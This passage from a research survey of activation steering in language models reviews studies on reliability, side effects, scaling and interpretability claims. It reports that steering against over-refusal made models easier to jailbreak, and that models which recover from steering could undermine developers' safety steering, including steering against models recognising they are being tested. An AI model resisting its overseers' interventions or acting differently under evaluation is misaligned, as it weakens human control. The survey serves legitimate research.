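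They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". An intervention counted as a success if the next 30 tokens mentioned the intended topic, one of ten simple ones. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings. The two lenses did best among the interpretability tools, succeeding 50 to 60 percent of the time with little loss of coherence. SAE features, probes and CAA-style vectors needed much larger changes to the activations, which made the output less coherent. In one SAE example, the model wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was "a yoga class in a tree".

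Prompting beat all of these tools. The lenses did well partly because they raise the score of a particular word and the test checks whether that word appears. No single token corresponds to "write in French", and Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens for it. No tool worked consistently across models on French, religious language or gendered language.

These comparisons use interpretability to label directions. Function vectors use more of it. To build one, researchers patch activations to find the attention heads with the largest effect when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, then add together those heads' average outputs. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from the overall difference in activations between contrasting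 examples, without a search for important components.

On Llama 2 Chat 7B, function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four precise tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. In-context vectors did better on both broad style tasks, making text less toxic and making it more positive. On the positivity task, the function vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors for each task but could not do so for function vectors. This gave in-context vectors an advantage, which makes their better results on style less convincing and the function vectors' better results on precise tasks more convincing.

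Function vectors did well on tasks where the selected heads had a large measured effect, such as naming capitals, and badly where even the top 20 heads had little effect, such as detoxification. Knowing which parts of the network matter therefore helped when a few parts produced most of the behaviour. When a behaviour is spread over much of the network, a vector from a few heads misses most of it. Adding the function vectors at two middle layers also improved performance on the style tasks by up to 21 percent.

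### What losing to a prompt implies

If a prompt outperforms a vector, that counts against the control claim, at least where both methods are available. It is only weak evidence against the representation claim, because prompts also work through the model's activations. If a prompt gets a model to write about baseball, something in the activations carries that topic, and a vector may fail only because it acts at the wrong tokens or with the wrong strength. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering at one layer with trained vectors scored 50.1 for showing the trait when the strength was constant and 74.7 when it varied by token, with coherence again matched to that of prompted text.

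A direction can also carry information about a concept but steer poorly, as Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues had found with probes. The other half of *AxBench* tests how well each method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, measured as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Probes scored 0.940 and differences of averages 0.942, both slightly better than asking a language model (0.929), but the same probe directions were nearly useless for steering. Training can also improve steering while worsening detection. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), raising the learning rate of a small trained add-on to Gemma 2 2B improved its AxBench steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 and lowered its detection score from 0.607 to 0.571.

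The relevant baseline for the representation claim is no steering. If turning up a feature labelled "coffee" doesn't make the model write more about coffee at any reasonable strength, the label is probably wrong about how the feature affects the output. Bhalla and colleagues found that features with this label sometimes stood for beans. The label may still be right about what activates the feature, as with the one for "primary". The failure is therefore evidence against the claim that the model uses the direction to write about the concept, but not against the claim that it encodes the concept there.

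Beating a prompt would not have settled the question either. Bhalla and colleagues measured the angles between the changes that different tools made to a model's activations for the same topic. The changes made by SAE features and the logit lens were almost at right angles, even when both succeeded in making the model mention the topic.

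## How reliable is steering, and does it still work on larger models?

Nearly all the scores so far are averages, and a vector can have a good average while failing on many individual prompts. Suppose that someone tests a steering vector on ten multiple-choice questions. For each question, the tester takes the model's score for the wanted answer and subtracts its score for the unwanted one. Adding the vector changes this gap as follows:

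| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap | +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average change in the gap is +1, which multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7, but the vector has no effect on two questions and makes the wanted answer less likely on three. A vector that raised the gap by exactly 1 on every question would have the same average but be much more dependable.

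### Variation across prompts, datasets and models

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied how results vary around the average for CAA, the method that averages activation differences over many contrast pairs. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait or attitude, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added each vector with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting gaps between the answers. They call the slope of this line, which is the change in the gap per unit of coefficient, "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

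In every dataset, the slope varied widely from question to question, and some slopes were negative, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the questions.

The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer, and this should have kept the vector from encoding the letter. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", and another vector worked better when the wanted answer was "A". A model can still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other, even when the letters are balanced in the data. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

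How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama were usually easy on Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although their effect was weaker on average, especially on Qwen. The more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less well the vectors tended to transfer. This is inconvenient because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

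Two models are a small sample. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These methods included function vectors, which come from selected attention heads, and task vectors. To make a task vector, a researcher shows the model five examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and records the activation at one layer. The researcher then runs a prompt without examples, replaces its activation with the recorded one, and checks whether the model does the task.

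Da Silva and colleagues used 11 such tasks and compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when the five examples were in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which steering recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy with examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
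| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the best layer for every combination. Even so, function vectors recovered nine tenths of the accuracy only about half the time. The researchers found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that explained which ones failed.

The function-vector method is based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, roughly a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. This is evidence against the assumption, at least for that model and task.

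Da Silva and colleagues tried a third method, DoLa, on ten models, and it clearly helped only two. DoLa adjusts the output probabilities by comparing the predictions of early and late layers. It doesn't change the activations, so its failures are less relevant to activation steering.

### Predicting success from the training data

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent by dataset. None of the seven ways they tried of writing the training prompts was clearly better than the others. More data of the same kind would not have helped much either, since in Braun's thesis, vectors made from 150 pairs were already nearly parallel to vectors made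 from 500 for most datasets.

Agreement among the training differences was a better guide. Braun and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for parallel ones. The earlier sycophancy example had three differences, (2, 1), (2, −2) and (2, 1), with an average of (2, 0). Their cosine similarities with that average are 0.89, 0.71 and 0.89. Compare these three:

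(3, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, −3)

Their average is (1, 0), the same direction as before. But the similarities are now 1, −0.32 and 0.32, so one pair points partly backwards and another points mostly in an unrelated direction. On datasets whose pairs agreed more, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

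(length of v)² / (variance of positive activations + variance of negative activations)

Here v is the steering vector, and each variance is summed over the entries of the activations. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. The overall correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in steerability. Agreement among the differences correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

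To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the average difference came to that direction, and was much less related to how many other features were active. Many failures may therefore come from a poor estimate of the direction, though they built the artificial data on the assumption that each behaviour has one. They also point out that their correlations do not show that better separation causes better steering.

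Researchers can also make the prediction after steering has begun. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a collection of 1.4 million steered texts on 150 concepts and a classifier that predicts from activations early in the text whether steering will succeed. For concepts outside its training data, the classifier scored around 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weights each possible outcome equally. Searching for a good coefficient then takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to finish every text.

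### Why a concept can be present but not steerable

A model's activations can contain a concept that a difference of averages misses completely. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the concept is present in (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but absent in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers always identifies the concept, because the product is 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. But both groups average (0, 0), so adding the difference between their averages would not change the activations.

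Real cases are less extreme. Braun projected the activations from hard-to-steer datasets onto the steering vector and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. A trained classifier could still separate them along a different direction, so the activations did contain the distinction, but the difference of averages captured it poorly.

A direction that separates the groups well may still not affect the output, as Li and colleagues found with probes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa counts how often the correct next token scores highest and uses this as a measure of how linearly available the concept is at that layer.

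On simple sums such as "2 + 5 =", the lens never gave the right answer at layer 18 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. A small non-linear network, trained to correct the activation before the output weights are applied, raised accuracy to 88 percent. The answer was therefore recoverable at layer 18, but not yet in the form the output weights use. By layer 23, the lens alone was right 69 percent of the time. Steering worked best at the layers where the lens was accurate. A linear probe separated the groups with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where adding the vector had no effect.

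In another test, Billa tried to make the same model put London landmarks in Paris. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, did nothing. With steering at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa then compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. The lens's best accuracy at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects, which almost never respond to steering. Without the concepts that scored below 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two models and at least 0.84 on the other three.

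These tests all have one-token answers. Steering such an answer in a late layer is close to raising the token's score directly, so success is little evidence of how the model handles the concept in earlier layers. The tests are also less informative about behaviour that develops over a whole reply, such as refusal, which responded to steering at the middle layer of a small Llama model in Billa's own experiments. Similarly, Turner's team made GPT-2-XL's output more loving by steering at layer 6.

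### Side effects

A vector that reliably changes its target behaviour may also change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects when researchers steered each of 67 behaviours on three models and measured the effect on the others. For instance, making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert.

The effects were often lopsided. Steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. In the simplest linear account, one direction both produces and measures each behaviour, a for A and b for B. Adding a would then change B by a·b, and adding b would change A by the same amount, so the two effects could not have opposite signs. Either the later layers must respond in a more complicated way, or the direction that produces a behaviour must differ from the one that measures it.

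Stronger steering also tends to do more harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures and at two model sizes. Any activation steering method that was more effective than prompting also had larger side effects overall.

A test of general knowledge can miss the most important side effects of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three requirements: steering should preserve general abilities, preserve behaviour closely related to the target, and keep preserving that behaviour when the prompts change. They tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests, so they included examples of proper refusals when building the vectors.

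Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models, and all 20 combinations made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, lowering the safety score by between 0.05 and 0.30. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering with a difference of average activations raised compliance with harmless requests from 84 to 92 percent on one test and from 43 to 58 percent on a harder one. It lowered the safety score on harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93, but from 0.55 to 0.27 when jailbreak text preceded the same requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method lowered a Qwen model's MMLU score by 29 percentage points.

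### Does size make steering harder?

The evidence on model size is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different methods and behaviours. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to refusal in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that it had less effect in larger models.

A larger model may need a larger steering coefficient. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), the graph of steering effect against coefficient for a 70-billion-parameter Llama looks like the graph for the 8-billion-parameter one, stretched toward higher coefficients. Both models reached the same peak effect, and the larger one's text degraded less at high coefficients. At the same modest coefficient, the larger model will look harder to steer, even though a higher coefficient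 could steer it just as far. This may explain some of the decline that Ali and colleagues found.

Results on truthfulness depended on the prompt. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reported that steering alone did not work well beyond 7 billion parameters, because larger models increasingly answered that they had no comment. When the prompt also contained examples, steering improved truthfulness at every size up to 65 billion. The method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on a set of pronoun puzzles from 78.1 to 80.0 percent. Most of its other gains on large models were similarly small, though some unsteered scores left little room for improvement.

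Several results suggest that steering still works on larger models. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. In the Pythia family of models, Billa found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at the larger sizes, although it levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Billa also cites 2026 work in which Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and used them to change its behaviour.

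How well steering works also depends on the method. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a non-linear predictor at each layer, extract the direction that most affects its predictions, and steer at every layer at once. They could steer some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) cites the same team's finding that newer and larger models can be more steerable under some interventions. Hoscilowicz's own experiments on Qwen models also show large effects at 30 billion parameters, but they change the prompt rather than the activations.

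### Models that recover in mid-answer

Larger models might also detect when steering has pulled their answers off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered each answer with an SAE feature unrelated to the request. Another model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30.

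In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering continued throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

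Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 percent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent of all answers. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in under 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The measure counts only explicit corrections, so it misses cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues also cannot tell whether size, architecture or training made the difference. The only other Llama in the comparison had 8 billion parameters.

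When the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time. Reading off-topic text can therefore prompt a correction, so the recoveries do not show that the model detects the steering itself. Recent on-topic words account for only part of the model's ability to stay on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, the model's own text after a correction helped it stay on topic more than an on-topic passage of the same length did.

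To look for the parts of the model involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues paired its ordinary answers with the wrong questions and found 26 SAE features that behaved differently on matched and mismatched pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while removing random features did not reduce restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but about three quarters of it remains without them. Only about half of the features were more active on mismatched pairs, so they are not all off-topic detectors.

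Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track when it goes off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 percent. Recovery could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also interfere with steering that its developers use for safety.

### Will single-vector steering stop working?

Recovery from steering is a minor problem at 3.8 percent, but *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an April 2026 post, argues that it could become a serious one. Steering works only when the vector is strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. If better models can recover from stronger vectors but still become incoherent at about the same strength, eventually no strength will work. The author is particularly concerned about plans to use steering against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being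 tested.

The post includes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author had Claude build a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" and add it while the models answered what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The models were also given five simple Python problems to check whether steering had damaged them. Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl" while still writing working code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, tested only on the three smallest models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without damaging the model also narrowed with size.

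The test is weak evidence for the general claim. It used only five coding problems, so one failure changes the score by 20 points. The main vector subtracts "hawk" rather than the correct answer, "falcon", so it may do little to suppress the correct answer. Readers objected that the author had tried only the simplest kind of steering, and one recommended using more layers. The author had also chosen facts that the models knew well. Larger models may store such facts more redundantly, which would make the facts harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test. The author accepted much of this and thought the most important factor was that a specific false fact is hard to produce, but still worried that the larger models were harder to steer than the smaller ones.

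One reader used a different method, which works through the model's weights, and reported no clear loss of effect up to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Because the method is different, this result is not evidence that steering with a single added vector works on larger models.

Another reader suggested that simply adding a vector pushes large models' activations into regions they never normally reach. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a possible remedy that uses a second network trained on a model's ordinary activations. After adding a steering vector, the researchers add some noise to the result and have the second network remove it, which moves the activation back towards realistic values while keeping the intended change. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, steering improved as they used more computation to train the second network. The April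 post's author would welcome such methods, but notes that safety plans would then depend on researchers continuing to find better ones as models improve.

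## What does a successful intervention show about the inside of the model?

In 2023, Turner's team considered its steering results stronger evidence about GPT-2-XL's representations than a successful probe would be, because a probe may find information that the model never uses.

The objection to probes is a good one. Joshi and colleagues cite research on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which probes could identify parts of speech from the model's activations with over 97 percent accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words nearly as well as before. Similarly powerful probes could even learn labels assigned at random.

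Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. But they may respond only because someone has pushed the activations along it. If the activations hardly ever vary along that direction without steering, the model isn't using it to represent anything.

### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues analyse such arguments with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. The first level, association, covers which things occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes one of them. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

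Their example of association is a probe on a model's twelfth layer that tells positive from negative text with 92 percent accuracy. This result shows that an outside classifier can read sentiment from that layer, but not that the model represents sentiment there. If most of the positive texts were reviews of children's films, the probe might be detecting children's films.

A researcher could steer a model with the difference between its average activations on positive and negative texts. If the model's reviews become more favourable, the researcher knows what this vector does at this layer and strength, on prompts like those tested. But the vector may still partly represent children's films, which the model may have learned to review kindly.

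A counterfactual question concerns a single run. For example, if a model continued the opening of a review with a complaint, would it have continued with praise had it represented the opening as positive? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps: infer from the observed run the other factors that contributed to the outcome, change the variable in question, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverified because patching performs only the second step.

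This seems too pessimistic for individual activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the same random seed, change one activation, and see exactly what the model would have written. It is harder to find out what the model would have written if it had "represented the opening as positive". The researcher can set the activations to any values, but doesn't know which values would change the sentiment and nothing else. Finding those values requires already knowing how the model represents sentiment, which the steering experiment was supposed to reveal.

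In Joshi and colleagues' terms, steering finds a handle on behaviour. The representation claim is stronger, because it requires the direction to be one of the variables the model uses in ordinary runs. A handle might instead mix several concepts, be one of many equally effective ones, or work through a shortcut the model doesn't normally take.

Papers often blur this difference. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, for example when a paper uses the verb "encodes" to describe a patching result. They classified the claims largely by their verbs, so the result is about loose wording and does not mean half the findings are wrong.

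### Why a steering vector may not be unique

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use a little linear algebra to argue that we can never identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour, because infinitely many others would have the same effect.

Let o be the list of scores that the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. Let J be a matrix, called the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which token i's score rises as entry j of the activation rises. For small changes,

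o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now suppose that Jw = 0 for some vector w, so that a small push along w changes no score. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w has the same first-order effect as v. The same is true of v + 2w, v − 5w and every other such combination.

For a small example, add a second token to the three-number example from the first section. The rows of J are then the old weights, (1, 2, −1), and (0, 1, 1) for the new token. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as before, Jv = (2.2, 0.8). The vector w = (−3, 1, −1) changes neither score, since −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0. Adding it gives

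v + w = (−2.4, 1.8, −1)

whose effects are −2.4 + 3.6 + 1 = 2.2 and 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, the same as before. The dot product of v and v + w is −1.44 + 1.44 = 0, so the two vectors are at right angles. As in the earlier example, the output alone can't show which of the two, if either, the model uses.

However, a vector at right angles to v can still change the effects. The vector x = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is also perpendicular to v, but Jx = (−0.4, −0.6), so adding x to v lowers the effects from (2.2, 0.8) to (1.8, 0.2).

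In this example, a vector like w must exist because J has more columns than rows. In a language model, J has more rows than columns, since there are a few thousand activation entries and tens of thousands of token scores or more, so a direction with exactly zero effect need not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the weaker claim that J's "effective rank" is low, meaning that many directions have much less effect than the strongest ones. A direction with a hundredth of the effect still matters if the vector added along it is a hundred times larger. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and a true w would need to have no effect on any of them.

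To estimate how many directions are invisible, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied appreciably. They found about 60 in a model with 4,096 activation entries and treated the rest as having no effect. But this count measures how activations vary across prompts, whereas J measures how the output responds when they change. In the small example, even if the third entry were 3 on every prompt, raising it by 1 would change the two scores by −1 and 1. If each prompt supplied one activation vector, 200 prompts could show at most 199 directions of variation in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions without variation are the ones without effect.

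The argument therefore holds only approximately in a real model. Many vectors probably have nearly the same effect as v, but only experiments can show how much they can differ from v.

### Examining the tests

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged activation differences over 50 pairs of prompts to get a steering vector v. They then generated text with v and with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and used classifiers to score both sets of text. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values under 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen.

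These small differences are weaker evidence than they appear. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn v by less than 6 degrees if v had length 10, but by 45 degrees if v had length 1, and the paper does not give v's length. Whatever the length, the new vector still contains all of v, so the test shows that steering with v tolerates some added noise. In the small example, by contrast, v + w had no component along v.

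Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing v with the first principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d was never above about 0.25. For sentiment on Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.54) and d was only 0.19. This would be striking only if both vectors clearly made the text more positive, because two vectors that did almost nothing would also give a small d. The paper gives no figures for how far either vector moved the scores from those of unsteered text, and it shows the effect of v only as curves on a graph.

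Some of the differences were not negligible by the paper's own standard. When Venkatesh and Kurapath averaged over 50 random vectors, d exceeded 0.2 for sentiment on both models and for politeness on Llama. In a test of different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those used to build the vectors. They attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but d is the difference divided by the spread of the scores, so more variable scores should make it smaller.

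The most direct test measured the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. This time the added perpendicular vector was as long as v. Adding it changed the scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as v itself had, when a vector with Jw = 0 would have changed them by nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more. But a replacement both undoes the effect of v and adds a new effect, so it should change them more. For formality on Qwen, v had moved the scores by a distance of 43.7 and the added vector by 40.9. If those two changes are at right angles, replacing one with the other should move the scores by

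√(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9

and the measured distance was 57.8. The comparison would come out this way for almost any pair of vectors, so it does not support their claim.

### How much does the exact direction matter?

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) provide better-controlled evidence in *STEERCHECK*. They used CAA to build a vector against sycophancy for Qwen3 14B and compared it with 960 other directions. They scaled each direction to disturb the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, then measured how far each one shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions.

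| Cosine similarity to the CAA vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so directions much closer to perpendicular than to parallel still produced nearly three quarters of the effect. A vector's success therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about which direction, if any, the model uses. The direction still matters, because the effect grew steadily with similarity and reversing the direction reversed the effect.

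The table may understate how much the exact direction matters. Some of the directions with a similarity of 0.30 came from the main components of the model's activations and others from the same contrast pairs as the CAA vector, so none was purely random and they may carry related information. This scaling method also gives a larger coefficient to a direction that disturbs predictions only slightly. The experiment covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

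Completely random directions had 26.5 percent of the effect on average. If the model responded linearly, this average would be close to zero, since a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Disturbing the model in any direction must therefore shift its answers somewhat. Adding the CAA vector changed the score by 4.23, and subtracting it changed the score by −3.90. These changes are nearly equal and opposite, so most of the vector's effect still comes from its direction.

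Luo and colleagues also found that a seemingly stricter control had partly compared the vector with near-copies of itself. For 320 of the directions, they reversed a random selection of the contrast pairs before averaging, which should cancel the concept and keep everything else about the method. But if all the differences lie along one line, reversing some of them still gives a vector on that line. A quarter of these directions had a similarity above 0.5 to the original vector. Four directions, all with a similarity above 0.8, outperformed the original, which was enough for it to fail a strict statistical test.

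### Does a successful edit show where the model stores something?

Researchers use interventions to support claims about location as well as direction. They find a part of the network that seems responsible for a behaviour, change it, and take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

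Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate a fact in a model. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The model then runs the noisy prompt again with the original activations restored at a few neighbouring MLP layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

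Next, the researchers edited one MLP layer at a time with ROME, a method that changes a layer's weights to install a false fact, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The tracing results barely predicted where these edits would work. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should have worked best there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

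One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

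They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, the results do not show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing finds where a model carries information, while editing finds where a change can alter its output. These edits changed weights instead of activations, but the same reasoning applies to steering.

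### Random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) applied a similar test to Inference-Time Intervention, which steers a few attention heads to make a model more truthful. They used Alpaca, which has 1,024 attention heads, and selected the 16 whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. With the method's own vectors, steering these heads clearly worked better than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This seemed like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

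However, the selected heads had an advantage. The same activations determined both which heads to steer and what to add to them. At a head whose activations barely separate true from false answers, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so a poor result there could be the fault of the vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by making true answers more probable relative to false ones. Their edit changes the residual stream x after the attention part of a layer as follows:

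new x = ordinary x + (a·o) × sum over chosen heads of Q_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and Q_h is the matrix that converts head h's output into a vector of the stream's length. Training sets a and the vectors b_h. At a given layer, the edit always adds a multiple of the same vector, and the multiplier, a·o, depends on the input.

At the selected heads, the trained edit did about as well as training across all heads. But edits at random heads were often just as good, including at sets of heads where the simpler vectors had failed. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training across all heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

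A successful edit is weaker evidence that a head is the right one if edits at wrong heads often succeed too. Here the rate of success at wrong heads was 5 out of 24, or about 21 percent. Even if an edit at the right head were certain to work, a success at one head would multiply the odds that it is the right one by at most 24/5, or 4.8. For sets of 16 heads, the factor is close to 1 because random sets did about as well as the selected ones. Success with the simpler vectors is more informative because random heads usually fail with them, but it may only confirm the probes' earlier finding that these heads' activations separate true answers from false ones.

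The experiment shows that even if editing a location makes the model truthful, it does not follow that the model stores truthfulness there. Truthfulness may still have a location. Training can make a head write something it never normally writes, so the success of edits to random heads does not settle which heads matter in ordinary runs. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. The trained edits were not strictly local either, because although only the chosen heads could add to the stream, the strength of the edit depended on every head in the layer and could therefore use information from outside the chosen set.

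The result also leaves room for a truthfulness direction in the residual stream. Every head adds to the same stream, so if later layers read truthfulness from a direction there, many heads should be able to push the stream along it. Each head in Alpaca can write to a 128-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional stream. If that part is random relative to the direction, the closest vector that the head can write will have a cosine similarity to it of about

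√(128/4,096) = 0.18

This is a poor match, but in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, directions with a similarity of only 0.12 had about half the original vector's effect. That experiment used a different model and behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Tests that would support a representation claim

Suppose a researcher has a vector that makes a model's film reviews more favourable. To find out whether the vector is the model's own representation of sentiment, she needs evidence about the model's activations along that direction when nobody is steering it.

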